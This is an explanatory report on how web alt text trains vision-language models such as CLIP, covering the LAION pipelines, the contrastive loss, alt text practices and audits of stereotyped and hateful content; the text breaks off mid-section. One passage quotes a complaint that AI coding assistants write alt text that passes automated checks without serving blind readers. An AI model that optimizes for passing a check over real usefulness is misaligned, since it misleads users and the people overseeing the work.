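# What web caption supervision teaches models about human intentions and values

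## How do web captions train a model?

Web caption supervision means training a model on images paired with text from the same web pages, with no labels written for the purpose. The method became prominent in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million such pairs. Earlier image classifiers mostly learned from photographs that annotators had sorted into a fixed set of categories, such as the thousand in the usual version of the ImageNet benchmark. Web text is easy to collect and covers far more things than any such list. Models trained on it are now used in image search, image generators and chat assistants that accept pictures. Models that handle images and text together are called vision-language models.

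The people who wrote the text had other purposes, though, such as selling shoes or filling in a field when their website software prompted them. Their assumptions about the people in their pictures went into the training data along with the names of the objects. How much a model learns of these assumptions depends partly on the data and partly on the training objective.

### From a web page to a training pair

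A clinic's website might show a photograph of a woman in blue scrubs beside a hospital bed. The page's HTML image tag gives the address of the picture file and often a short piece of alt text. Browsers show alt text when they cannot display the image, screen readers read it aloud to blind users, and search engines index it. The clinic's alt text could be "our friendly team".

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how such a tag ends up in a public dataset. They worked for LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, and started from Common Crawl, which has archived the web since 2008. Common Crawl publishes a snapshot roughly every month, each covering about three billion pages. They searched its metadata for image tags with alt text, sorted the texts by language and downloaded the pictures. They then removed duplicates, image files under five kilobytes, and texts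 of fewer than five characters, so "Our friendly team" is long enough to keep.

At this point LAION had about 50 billion pairs, most of them poor matches, and it used CLIP to filter them. CLIP turns any image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way, from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to -1 (opposite). LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26. That removed about nine pairs in ten and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English text. A score of 0.28 is a good match on this scale. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) reports that in CommonPool, a comparable collection of 12.8 billion lightly cleaned pairs, a cut at 0.281 with the same CLIP model keeps only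 the top 30%. It also found that the cut excludes some groups of people more than others.

A model trained on web captions filters for quality the web captions used to train the next model. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that this filtering ties OpenCLIP, the open family of models trained on LAION data, closely to OpenAI's original CLIP.

The captions that remain are oddly written. Schuhmann and colleagues print examples such as "Green Apple Chair", "sun snow dog" and "pink, japan, aesthetic image". In *Scaling Up Vision-Language Pre-training for Image Captioning*, Hu, Gan and colleagues (2021) used simple rules instead of a similarity filter to build ALT200M, a set of 200 million pairs. They kept the longest fragment of each long alt text, discarded texts with very rare words, and deleted boilerplate such as "stock image". The median text has 11 words. For privacy,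 they also replaced the names of people and places with placeholder tokens, so a caption that named the nurse and her town would still mention her job but not either name.

### What the loss rewards

In developing CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*) first trained a network to predict the exact words beside each picture. It learned three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that ignored word order. They attributed the difficulty to the variety of descriptions, comments and other text that appears with images, so they set the easier task of matching each text in a batch to its image. Switching the simpler baseline to this task made its learning about four times more efficient again.

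Two networks do the work, one encoding images and one encoding texts. For a batch of *N* pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image *i* and text *j*. The contrastive loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{k s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{k s_{ij}}}-\log\frac{e^{k s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{k s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left fraction is the probability that the model gives to the matching text for image *i*, out of all the texts in the batch, and the right fraction is the probability it gives to the matching image for text *i*, out of all the images. The multiplier *k* (the inverse of what the paper calls the temperature) stretches the differences between scores. Training adjusts *k* from a starting value of about 14, up to a maximum of 100.

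Here is a batch of three, with invented scores and *k* set to 10 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Image | "our friendly team" | "size 9, free delivery" | "sun snow dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in scrubs | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Running shoe | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Dog in snow | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For the woman in scrubs, the three scores become $e^{3}$, $e^{2}$ and $e^{1}$, or about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. The probability of the right text is 20.1 out of 30.2, or 0.67, and its negative logarithm is 0.41. The probabilities for the shoe and the dog are 0.84 and 0.94, which add terms of 0.17 and 0.07, so the average is 0.21. The columns happen to give the same three values in another order, so the loss for the batch is also 0.21. A model that guesses at random would have a loss of 1.10. Training then changes both networks slightly to raise the scores on the diagonal and lower the others.

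"Our friendly team" does not mention the woman, the scrubs or the bed in the photograph, and nobody can check the friendliness. Its loss is still low, because clinics put that phrase beside pictures of staff and shoe shops do not. "A colour photograph" is accurate, but it fits all three images equally well, so the model can do no better than chance at matching it to the right one, and that text's term in the loss stays at 1.10. The loss is lower for wording that distinguishes one image from the others in the batch, even if that wording is false or does not describe the image.

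Suppose a photograph from another clinic, of a man in scrubs with the alt text "meet our nurses", replaces the shoe. The woman's picture scores 0.3 with both clinics' texts, so the probability of the right text drops to 0.47 and the loss term for her picture rises from 0.41 to 0.76. To lower it again, training has to find a feature that goes with one phrase more than with the other. That feature could be a logo in the corner, or the sex of the person if "nurses" appears more often beside women across the dataset, though in this batch the person's sex would point to the wrong picture. Over millions of batches, the model keeps a clue that helps on average, even if the pattern holds only for web pages that show nurses and not for nurses themselves. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so near-duplicates of this kind must be common.

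Printed words in a picture are a very strong clue of the same sort. When a caption repeats them, the model can match the pair by reading. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* describes this effect.

Many newer models use a variant of this method. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that SigLIP, a CLIP-type family from Google, treats each combination of image and text as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the two belong together. The batch of three pairs becomes nine questions, three of which have the answer "yes". The score is calculated differently, but it still depends only on whether the model correctly matches texts and images that came from the same place.

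Once trained, CLIP can sort images into categories without labelled examples of them. A user writes candidate texts, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor", and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. Much of the evidence about what these models associate with different kinds of people comes from such tests.

### Generators and chat assistants

Developers also use these pairs to train models that generate images from captions. In the usual method, diffusion, they add random noise to a picture and train a network to remove it with the caption as a guide. After enough examples, the network can produce a new picture from pure noise and a caption. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open generator of 2022, was trained on subsets of LAION-5B. For one subset, LAION used a simple scoring model on top of CLIP embeddings to select attractive images, so a machine had already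 applied a judgement of taste to a very large number of pictures before the generator was trained on them.

Chat assistants use caption-trained models to process images. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design. A SigLIP 2 encoder turns the picture into a grid of embeddings, and a small connecting network merges each two-by-two block into one unit. The language model then processes these units alongside the user's words. The developers first train only the connecting network, then train all the parts together in stages of about a trillion tokens (word-sized pieces of data).

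Web captions reach such an assistant in two ways. First, its encoder has already been trained on them. Second, the Qwen team collected new image-text pairs from the web and had an earlier Qwen model rewrite the text, which is called recaptioning. That model could see both the picture and the original wording, so some of what the first writer wrote may remain in the more fluent version.

### Which encoders and datasets are in use

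*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most multimodal models still used a separately pretrained vision encoder as of November 2026, and names SigLIP 2 as a common choice. Google trained SigLIP 2 on WebLI, a collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt texts in 109 languages, and drew 90% of the training pairs from English pages. It also applied filters meant to reduce skew in how sensitive attributes are represented and what they are associated with, and added other objectives to the matching task, including caption writing. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 70 encoders with three small language models, lists training on images alone among the common alternatives to learning from captions.

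Some developers are moving away from separately pretrained encoders. Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 has no separate encoder. Brown and colleagues found that an encoder trained from scratch does as well as a pretrained one when both use the same data and total computing power. They add that released encoders, which have seen far more data, might still help. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) found that, early in training, a released encoder mostly helps the model use an image's layout, especially to read text. On digits in questions about documents, seeing the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, and by only two or three points without one.

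Dropping the pretrained encoder does not entirely remove web captions from training. Brown and colleagues trained models from scratch on image-text pairs collected from the web, using captions that a Qwen model had rewritten.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) note in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* that the public dataset LAION-400M remains popular in academic research. LAION distributes links and text without the images, so the dataset shrinks as pages go offline. The copy that Girrbach and colleagues downloaded in September 2022 contained 90.7% of the original. LAION withdrew the larger LAION-5B in December 2023, after an audit found child sexual abuse material in it.

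Developers of commercial models disclose much less. OpenAI never released CLIP's training pairs, but it did explain that it gathered them by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 query terms. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes its caption data as mostly Chinese and English pairs "from web sources". Gemma 3, the previous generation of Google's open models, used a frozen SigLIP encoder, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training data in one sentence, which lists web documents, code, images and audio but identifies no image-text dataset. Outsiders can therefore trace a stereotype from data to model only where the data are open, and the models with open data are mostly older and smaller than the ones people use.

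### Associations, values and intentions

An association is any statistical tie in the data, such as the one between "sun snow dog" and white backgrounds. Most associations are harmless, and many make the model useful. A stereotype is a systematic association between a social group and a trait or role. Girrbach and colleagues found one in LAION-400M, where men and people whom a classifier labelled as Black or Middle Eastern appear with crime-related text more often than chance would predict.

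A norm is a shared expectation about what is usual, proper or worth mentioning. If caption writers put "male nurse" under some pictures and just "nurse" under others, they are following a norm about which nurses need the extra word. A value is something people hold to be good or right. The caption "aesthetic image" expresses a value, though a minor one. Frequency alone cannot distinguish values from norms. For example, a dataset with many pictures of people smoking at parties would show that this was usual, but not whether anyone approved of it.

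An intention is what a person is trying to bring about, and a captioned photograph can involve several people's intentions, which need to be distinguished. The clinic's web editor wrote "our friendly team" to attract patients. The nurse in the picture may be trying to adjust a drip, or just to get through a photo shoot. Years later, somebody asks a chat assistant about the picture, perhaps because they are choosing a clinic for a parent. The caption is direct evidence only of the editor's purpose, which led to the caption but isn't stated in it.

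Computer-vision researchers often use "alignment" to mean a good fit between an image and its text, while AI safety researchers use it to mean how far a system's behaviour fits what people intend and value. An image and its text can match perfectly and carry no information about what anyone wants, so "image-text match" is the safer term for the first meaning, with "alignment" kept for behaviour.

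Recognising a value is also different from acting on it. CLIP might place a photograph of a man kicking a dog closer to "cruelty" than to "kindness" in its embedding space. That would show that it matches the two words to different pictures, but it does nothing more with the difference unless somebody builds a system around it. A chat assistant with the same encoder could label the photograph correctly and then either help its user hurt a dog or refuse. Which it does depends heavily on its language model and on training that came after the captions.

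## Who writes alt text, and for what purpose?

The official purpose of alt text is to replace a picture for someone who cannot see it. It has been part of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the standard behind accessibility rules in Europe and elsewhere, since their first version in 1999. But people also fill the field with product titles, search keywords, lines from news stories and file names. A dataset like LAION-5B, with its billions of scraped image-text pairs, therefore mixes descriptions written for blind readers with text written for other purposes, and the pairs aren't labeled to show which is which.

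### What the guidelines ask for

Under WCAG, as quoted in Carleton University's *Alt text should appear on some images*, alt text should "convey the same meaning as the image", which takes more than describing what the image shows. That meaning depends on the page, according to *Alternative text (alt text)* (2026), a guide from the accessibility company AccessiWay. A magnifying-glass icon that opens a search box should have the alt text "Search the site", because a listener needs to know what the button does. A purely decorative picture should have an empty alt attribute, so that screen readers skip it. Most other pictures need about a sentence, often within 125 characters.

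web.dev, Google's site for web developers, offers as a model the alt text of a photograph of ladybirds resting on "my prize rose bush". The photograph can show the insects and the leaves. It can't show whose bush it is or how the owner feels about it, but a visitor to that gardener's page might well want to know. So even exemplary alt text can contain an owner and a value judgement that are nowhere in the picture.

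Some of the advice has side effects once the text becomes training data. AccessiWay tells writers to repeat any words in the picture verbatim. A blind visitor to a shop needs to hear what the banner announces, but a CLIP model can match the resulting pair just by reading the words in the image. Writers should also leave out whatever the surrounding text already covers. If a shop prints the name of a shoe beside its photograph, the alt text can mention the tread instead. The visitor gets both pieces of information, but the training pair contains only the photograph and the alt text, so the shoe's name is missing.

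### What websites supply

Every February WebAIM, a research group in Utah, runs an automated accessibility check on the home pages of the top million websites. McSaveney (2026), in *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build*, reports that 53.1% of the pages in the 2026 scan had at least one image without alt text. AccessiWay reports that 16.2% of individual images lacked it, down from 18.5% a year earlier (WebAIM, 2025). But the average number of images on a home page rose from 58.6 to 66.6, so about eleven per page lacked alt text in both years.

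Even when an image has alt text, the text may be useless. Wissiak, in *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*, quotes the 2026 finding that 10.8% of images with alt text had questionable or repetitive text, such as "image", "blank", a file name, or a copy of the words next to the image. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) found that more than one in four images had missing, questionable or repetitive alt text.

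Even that is probably an undercount, because software catches only the crudest failures. Paxman (2025), in *Halt the fault in your alt*, a note for web editors at the University of Waterloo, points out that automated checkers are guaranteed to detect only whether the attribute is present. An empty attribute also passes, because it is correct for decorative images. Stimpunks, a mutual-aid organisation for neurodivergent and disabled people, reports in *alt text* that 822 of the 2,594 images on its own site had empty alt text, and that only 18 of those should have. The rest were book covers, portraits, artwork and photographs of the community at events. This is only one site, but its owners publicly advocate for alt text.

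Under LAION's method, an image without alt text never becomes a training pair. In *Concadia*, Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021) sampled 10,000 articles from English Wikipedia and estimated that about 91% of the site's images had a visible caption but only 6% had alt text. A crawler that collects only alt text would therefore miss nearly all the images that Wikipedia's volunteers have captioned.

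Useless alt text can still pass LAION's length filter, which requires at least five characters. "Image" has exactly five, and a file name like IMG_4021.jpg has twelve. CLIP filtering should remove most of this text because it is unrelated to what the picture shows.

Some alt text looks informative but has little to do with blind readers. Stony Brook University's *How to Make Images Accessible and Write Effective Alt Text* warns staff against treating alt text as "an SEO field", meaning a place for search-engine keywords. Carleton University lists search visibility and marketing among the benefits of alt text. AccessiWay's example of going too far is "dog puppy labrador retriever cheap dog food". Google treats such text as spam, and it would be tiresome to hear read aloud. But it might well get a low loss in CLIP training, since it would fit few other pictures in a batch.

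Other alt text exists because a form or a law requires it. Waterloo's website software blocks an upload until the editor enters alt text or marks the picture as decorative. The European Accessibility Act, enforceable since June 2025, gives companies a legal reason to fill the field, and AccessiWay lists alt text among the most frequently cited issues in American accessibility lawsuits. An editor who wants to finish an upload can fill the field with a couple of words and little thought.

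### Replacing a picture or adding to it

Kreiss and colleagues distinguish two kinds of text by whether the writer expects the reader to see the picture. A description replaces the image, while an accompanying caption (which they call simply a "caption") adds to an image the reader can see. In their example, from Wikipedia's article on bananas, the alt text describes a grocery-store photo of several bunches of bananas, and the caption explains that Cavendish bananas are the main variety sold worldwide. Few people would print "several bunches of bananas" under a picture of bananas, since speakers tend to leave out what a listener already knows, a principle the philosopher Paul Grice stated as a maxim.

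To compare alt text descriptions with captions, Kreiss and colleagues collected 96,918 Wikipedia images that had both, along with the paragraph that followed each image in the page's code. They removed descriptions that were only filler such as "alt text", file names, or notes referring the reader to the caption. The remaining descriptions averaged 14.5 words and the captions 12.8, but the captions used a 50% larger vocabulary. Proper names made up more than 26% of the caption data and more than 15% of the description data. The most frequent word pairs in captions included "San Francisco" and "Tour de France", while those in descriptions included "white shirt", "baseball cap" and "dark hair". Someone who learned about people only from the descriptions would therefore learn a lot about their clothes but little about their identities.

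The researchers then tested whether readers notice the difference. They showed participants an image with one of four texts: its original description, its original caption, a model-generated description, or a model-generated caption. Participants rated how useful the text would be for imagining the picture, and how much they learned from it that they could not have learned from the picture. Of 421 people recruited online, 277 remained after exclusions set in advance. Descriptions scored higher on the first question and captions on the second. The same held for the generated texts, although they came from the weakest of the team's three models and participants more often rejected them as unrelated to the image.

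Which text is "better" therefore depends on its purpose, and a single score for image-text match cannot capture that. The raters could see the pictures, so the experiment is not direct evidence of what blind people need. But Kreiss and colleagues cite earlier work with blind and low-vision users, who wanted descriptions of news photographs to name the politicians in them and say what they were doing. So a good replacement for an image may also need information that is not in the image.

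The paper classifies Conceptual Captions, a Google dataset of about three million web images with cleaned-up alt text, as a collection of descriptions because alt text is mainly meant to replace images. That looks too generous, since people often use the alt text field for something else. The distinction by purpose would be more useful if it were based on the writer's intent rather than the HTML attribute.

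### How purpose shapes the wording

According to Kreiss and colleagues, Alikhani and colleagues (2020) used a finer classification to examine how texts from several sources relate to their images. They asked whether a text describes what is visible, gives a subjective reaction, describes an action, tells a story, or supplies "meta" information, such as how the photograph was taken. One text can do several of these. For the clinic's photograph of a woman in blue scrubs, "a woman beside a hospital bed" is visible content and "our friendly team" is mostly subjective. "Adjusting a drip" would be an action, "on her first day after the strike" would be part of a story, and "staff photo, 2019" would be meta information. A reader could check only the first of these against the picture with much confidence.

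One example that Hu and colleagues print from ALT200M pairs a photograph of a woman pointing at the camera with the text "I got you". The words could be a joke, a song lyric, a promise of help or an advertising slogan. They don't mention a woman, a finger or a camera, so they don't describe the photograph, but they may have worked well on the original page. Hu and colleagues also print a text that probably came from a news story, others that are not well-formed language, and several phrases of two to four words. At least 5% of the texts in the collection have no more than two words.

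These habits also appear in the captions that models write. Hu and colleagues compared a captioning model trained only on COCO, for which paid annotators described pictures without seeing any surrounding page, with one trained on the alt text in ALT200M. For one photograph, the COCO model wrote "a woman holding a pink umbrella over her head", while the alt-text model, prompted with "a picture of", wrote "a geisha". For another, the COCO model described a man in a hat in front of "a large metal instrument", and the alt-text model wrote "a bavarian musician playing a tuba".

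Website owners often know what their pictures show and use the specific word for it, so alt text is a rich source of names for things. It teaches models words like "tuba", but also to mention occupations and nationalities that a viewer can only guess at from clothes. When Hu and colleagues trained the alt-text model further on COCO, it wrote "a woman in a kimono holding a purple umbrella" and "a man in a green hat playing a tuba". It still used "kimono" and "tuba" but no longer called the woman a geisha or the man Bavarian. These are a handful of examples chosen for a figure, but they suggest that a model learns both a vocabulary and a way of describing people from its captions, and that further training can change the way it describes people without erasing the vocabulary.

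The alt-text model also tended to produce very short captions until it was trained on COCO. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the many short texts in the alt-text data.

### What the page adds

Besides the words themselves, a reader of a web page has the headline, the neighbouring paragraphs and some reason for being there. Kreiss and colleagues measured part of what this context is worth by training models to write descriptions and captions with and without it. They scored the results with CIDEr, which counts how many words and phrases a generated text shares with the one a person wrote and gives more weight to rare ones. These are the scores for one of their models:

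| What the model received | Writing descriptions | Writing accompanying captions |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Image and an unrelated paragraph | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Image and the paragraph after it | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Image and the other kind of text | 0.28 | 0.19 |

From the image alone, the model did about half as well on captions as on descriptions. The gap almost vanished when the researchers shuffled the texts among the images and trained another of their models, so vocabulary doesn't explain it. Adding the neighbouring paragraph raised the caption score by half and the description score by about a tenth. An unrelated paragraph didn't help, so the gain came from the topic of the page rather than from having more text to copy. The strongest of the three models scored higher on captions than on descriptions once it had the paragraph.

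*CapText* (Ghosh and Anupam, 2023) asked a language model to write captions from only the human-written alt text and the paragraph from the page, without the image. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the model scored 1.73, compared with 1.14 for the best earlier model, which did process the image. This is less surprising because a person had already described the image in the alt text. Still, it suggests that when a decent description is available, the page contains most of what else a caption needs.

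Even so, the model's caption could leave out why an image was used. Wikipedia's article on ambiguity includes John Tenniel's drawing of the Caterpillar from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The human caption explains that the creature's head can be seen as a man's face in profile or as a caterpillar's head with its front legs showing, which is why the drawing is in that article. The model was given a paragraph about ambiguity and a detailed description of the drawing, but its caption was "The caterpillar and the girl", which doesn't mention the two ways of seeing the head.

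Datasets of image-text pairs offer even less help. Suppose the clinic had bought its photograph of the woman in scrubs from a stock agency. A newspaper could use the same picture with the alt text "nurses vote on strike action", and a uniform shop could use it with "V-neck top, easy care". The newspaper's readers would understand that the woman represents nurses in general, and the shop's customers would hardly look at her face. A model trained on the pairs would get three texts with almost nothing in common and no hint that they had different readers, topics and purposes. It could learn from the newspaper's pair that this woman is about to strike, when she may only have posed for the photograph and never worked in a hospital.

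The guidelines unintentionally make this worse. Good alt text doesn't repeat the surrounding text, so the more carefully a writer fits it to the page, the less sense it may make on its own.

### When software writes the text

Software now writes some alt text too. WebAIM suspects that AI-assisted coding contributed to the rise in accessibility errors in 2026, when the share of home pages with at least one detectable failure rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. But fewer images lacked alt text than in 2025, and the share of existing alt text that the scan flagged as questionable fell from 13.4% to 10.8%. These improvements would be consistent with coding tools and image-captioning models filling in the field, but they could have other causes, and the scan does not separate text that people wrote from text that software generated.

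McSaveney argues that a code generator working from a vague prompt gets alt text wrong because it cannot know what an image is for. This seems too strong for an agent that has built the whole page and can read its headline and paragraphs, given how much one paragraph helped the far weaker models in Concadia. Such an agent may still not know why the client chose that picture, if nobody has put the reason in the prompt. McSaveney also quotes a more specific complaint from Andrew Chung of Level Access, which sells accessibility testing tools, that coding assistants "optimize for a passing check, not a correct experience". For example, a fluent sentence about a woman in blue scrubs would pass any automated check, even if the picture links to the appointments page.

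*State of HTML 2026で見る、Webアクセシビリティの現在地* (中村, 2026) reports that 47% of web developers in the State of HTML 2026 survey thought AI-assisted coding was good for accessibility, while 29% thought it was bad. In the same survey, 91% named descriptive alt text among their usual practices. That is hard to reconcile with WebAIM's counts unless the people who answer such surveys are unusually conscientious or someone else uploads the images.

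Generated alt text should be cleaner training data, with fewer file names and keyword lists. But a captioning model that is given only the picture has to select what is relevant without the page's context, much like COCO's annotators, so its output is weak evidence of what the site's owner wanted. A crawler that collects alt text from the web cannot easily distinguish generated text from human-written text.

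### What the pair still reveals

The wording of alt text often shows what kind of purpose it serves. "Free delivery" is a shop's advertising, while a file name probably wasn't written with readers in mind. The differences between descriptions and captions in Concadia were regular enough for even a weak model to reproduce, so a classifier could probably sort a good share of alt texts into descriptions, captions, advertising and filler. Dataset builders could then add these labels to the image-text pairs, so that a model could at least learn that "our friendly team" and "a woman beside a hospital bed" are different kinds of statement.

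The writer's particular purpose is much harder to recover. No classifier can tell from the text "I got you" and a picture of a woman pointing whether the page sold insurance or reported on a surprise party. What the woman herself meant by pointing is a separate question. A model may guess well when one use of a picture is far more common than the others, but its guess then reflects the usual purpose rather than evidence about this writer. Much of the missing evidence exists in Common Crawl, which archived whole pages, including the headlines and paragraphs around each image, but LAION kept only the image-text pairs.

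## What have audits found in the datasets?

Several research groups have examined LAION's public datasets to see how their image-text pairs present people. Some typed words into a search engine and looked at the pictures, some ran hate-speech detectors over the alt text, and some used image classifiers to label the people shown. All found lopsided associations, but their size and likely cause depend a good deal on the method.

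### Searching by hand

LAION-400M came with an online search portal that used CLIP to find the images whose embeddings were closest to that of a typed word. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched it for ordinary words that September and reported the results in *Multimodal datasets*. "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty", "mummy", "Latina", "big" and "small" all returned images from pornographic sites. Some of the images showed rape. The researchers also searched for "CEO", "terrorist", "school girl" and "school boy", and concluded that a search engine built on this data risked spreading sexualised pictures of women and a Eurocentric view of everyone else.

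Such searches prove that the dataset contains this material, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. The portal returned the few images, out of 400 million, that CLIP rated closest to the query. If CLIP had learned from OpenAI's data to link "Latina" with pornography, it would rank pornographic images first even if they were a tiny fraction of the images with that word in their alt text.

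Birhane and colleagues saw this problem and examined the alt text itself. They selected every text containing "Desi" (a word for people from the Indian subcontinent), "Nun" or "Latina", and counted how many had one of seven sexual terms in the text or the image's web address. They then compared the result with LAION's flag for each image, which rated it as unlikely to be explicit, unsure or explicit.

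| Word in the alt text | Matching texts | With a term from the list | Of those, flagged by LAION as unlikely to be explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34% | 79% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 59% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 38% |

They took the last column as evidence that LAION's flag was unreliable. It may also be evidence that the word list was unreliable, since it included "hot", "adult" and "sex". If the check matched strings inside longer words, it would have counted any web address containing "photo" as pornographic, because "photo" contains "hot". There is also no comparison word, such as "Swedish" or "plumber", to show whether one third is unusual.

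Counting only the images that LAION's own flag marked as explicit gives a more cautious figure. For "Latina", that is 918 images, or 2.4% of the matches, more than double the rate of under 1% that LAION gave for the whole dataset. For "Desi", it is 0.5%. The stricter count therefore still supports the association with "Latina", but the association with "Desi" depends on how reliable the word list is.

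### Counting hateful text

Two years later Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION’s Den*, replaced the word list with pysentimiento, an open-source text classifier. It gives each text three probabilities: that it is hateful, that it targets a particular person or group, and that it is aggressive. From these the team computed a Hate Content Rate (HCR), the percentage of texts that score above a threshold $\tau$:

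$$\mathrm{HCR}(\tau)=100\times\frac{\text{number of texts scoring above }\tau}{\text{number of texts scored}}$$

They usually set the threshold at 0.5 and counted a text if any one of its three scores passed it.

The team compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, to find out whether the larger dataset had a higher rate of hateful text. They drew 100,000 rows from each of the 32 files in LAION-400M and the 128 files in LAION-2B-en, which gave 3.2 million and 12.8 million texts. The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en.

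The paper's abstract reports a relative increase of "nearly 12%". The rate rose by 0.046 percentage points, from 0.298% to 0.344%, which is fewer than five extra texts in 10,000 but a relative increase of 15%. The abstract's figure is lower because it comes from a deliberately cautious comparison between the bottom of the larger dataset's confidence interval (0.341%) and the top of the smaller one's (0.304%). The absolute number is still large, since 0.344% of 2.32 billion is about eight million texts.

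Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse, but the two datasets they compare differ in more than size, as they partly acknowledge. LAION kept pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3 for LAION-400M and lowered the threshold to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, and the second crawl may have drawn on worse parts of the web. LAION's files list each pair's similarity score, so a fairer test would be to drop pairs below 0.3 from the larger dataset and recompute the rate of hateful content. If the difference disappeared, the looser filter would explain it, not the dataset's size.

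The 0.3% rate is less reliable than the comparison. Pysentimiento's hate detector was trained on HatEval, a collection of tweets about women and immigrants, and *Improving Automatic Hate Speech Detection with Multiword Expression Features* (2021) reports that 42% of those tweets are hateful. Alt text, by contrast, is mostly product names and place names. When hateful text is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose 10 texts in 10,000 are hateful, and the detector catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 0.25% of the rest. It then flags 33 texts, or 0.33%, which is close to the observed rate, but three-quarters of them are harmless.

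*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of the same audit, prints some examples of this sort. A joke begging somebody to tell a man to "BURN these pants" scores 0.517 for aggression, just enough to count. A personalised T-shirt also counts, because the detector classifies it as targeting someone. A political headline about spending on illegal immigrants scores 0.902 for hatefulness, and readers would disagree about whether it deserves that. The highest scores in the table are for violent pornography, and few people would dispute those.

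An error rate that was the same in both datasets would inflate both results alike, so it can't by itself explain the rise. Errors could explain it if the larger dataset had proportionally more joke T-shirts and angry headlines, but nobody has checked whether it does.

The 2023 audit also tested whether LAION's image filter removes hateful text as a side effect. About 6% of the images in LAION-2B-en that the filter rated unsafe had text with a hatefulness score above 0.5, compared with 0.24% of those it rated safe. The filter therefore helps, but many hateful texts remain because far more images are rated safe. The audit also found descriptions of sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive pictures, which a filter that checks only images can't catch.

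Girrbach and colleagues labeled the people in LAION-400M, as the next part describes, and later ran the same detector over all the alt text in their copy of the dataset. Hateful, targeted and aggressive scores were all more common for alt text beside pictures of women than of men. Many of the alt texts that scored highest for hatefulness were again pornographic. The difference between women and men is partly built into the detector, because hostility to women is one of the two things it was trained to find.

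### Labelling 200 million people

A text classifier cannot identify who is in a picture, so Girrbach and colleagues put a box around every person they could detect in LAION-400M. They discarded boxes less than 30 pixels on a side because automatic gender labels no longer reliably match human ones below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

Each box needed labels for perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity. For gender, three image-capable chat models labelled the same three million boxes. The researchers kept a balanced sample of 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, with a looser rule for boxes that showed both men and women. They used this sample to train a small classifier, built on SigLIP, which then labelled the whole dataset.

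The procedure for race began with an extra step, a search of the alt text for words connected with each of seven groups, mostly names of countries. The researchers kept a box only if all three chat models assigned it to the group that the word suggested. If a caption contained "India", for example, all three had to label the person South Asian. The labels all matched the keyword in 33.5% of the boxes for the Black category but only 2.7% for the Latino category. The classifier therefore learned each group from its most stereotypical members, because the filter removed people whom the models labeled differently.

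Two people then labelled 648 images as a check. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

On race, the average kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and a person and 0.654 between the two people, so the classifier did nearly as well as another person. But if the seven groups and the "unclear" option were all used equally often, a kappa of 0.654 would mean that two people gave different answers for about three pictures in ten. They disagreed most over White, Latino and Middle Eastern people, and over East and Southeast Asians. On gender, nobody confused men with women. The disagreements were over whether a picture was clear enough to judge, and the classifier sometimes relied on clothing when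 most of the person was hidden.

These labels describe how people look to a classifier and two annotators, and they have no category for non-binary people. Girrbach and colleagues warn that people who reuse such labels can mistake them for facts about identity. They release the gender and race labels only on request and for research.

By this count, 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show people labelled White, four times as many as the next largest group, Black. More than half have no clear race label. Only 17% of the images show both men and women. The alt text of the other images can refer to only one gender, so a model has plenty of opportunity to learn which words go with men and which go with women.

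The researchers also counted country names in the alt text. Among pictures with people in them, the United States is named most often (603,457), closely followed by India (601,939), so the imbalance isn't simply between the West and everywhere else. Relative to population, though, India is far behind the United States, and Africa, South America and Southeast Asia also have few pictures.

### Crime words, sentiment and topics

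Girrbach and colleagues next collected the images whose alt text contained any of 63 crime-related words and looked at who was in them. For each group they computed a relative change:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{share of the crime-word images}-\text{share of all images}}{\text{share of all images}}$$

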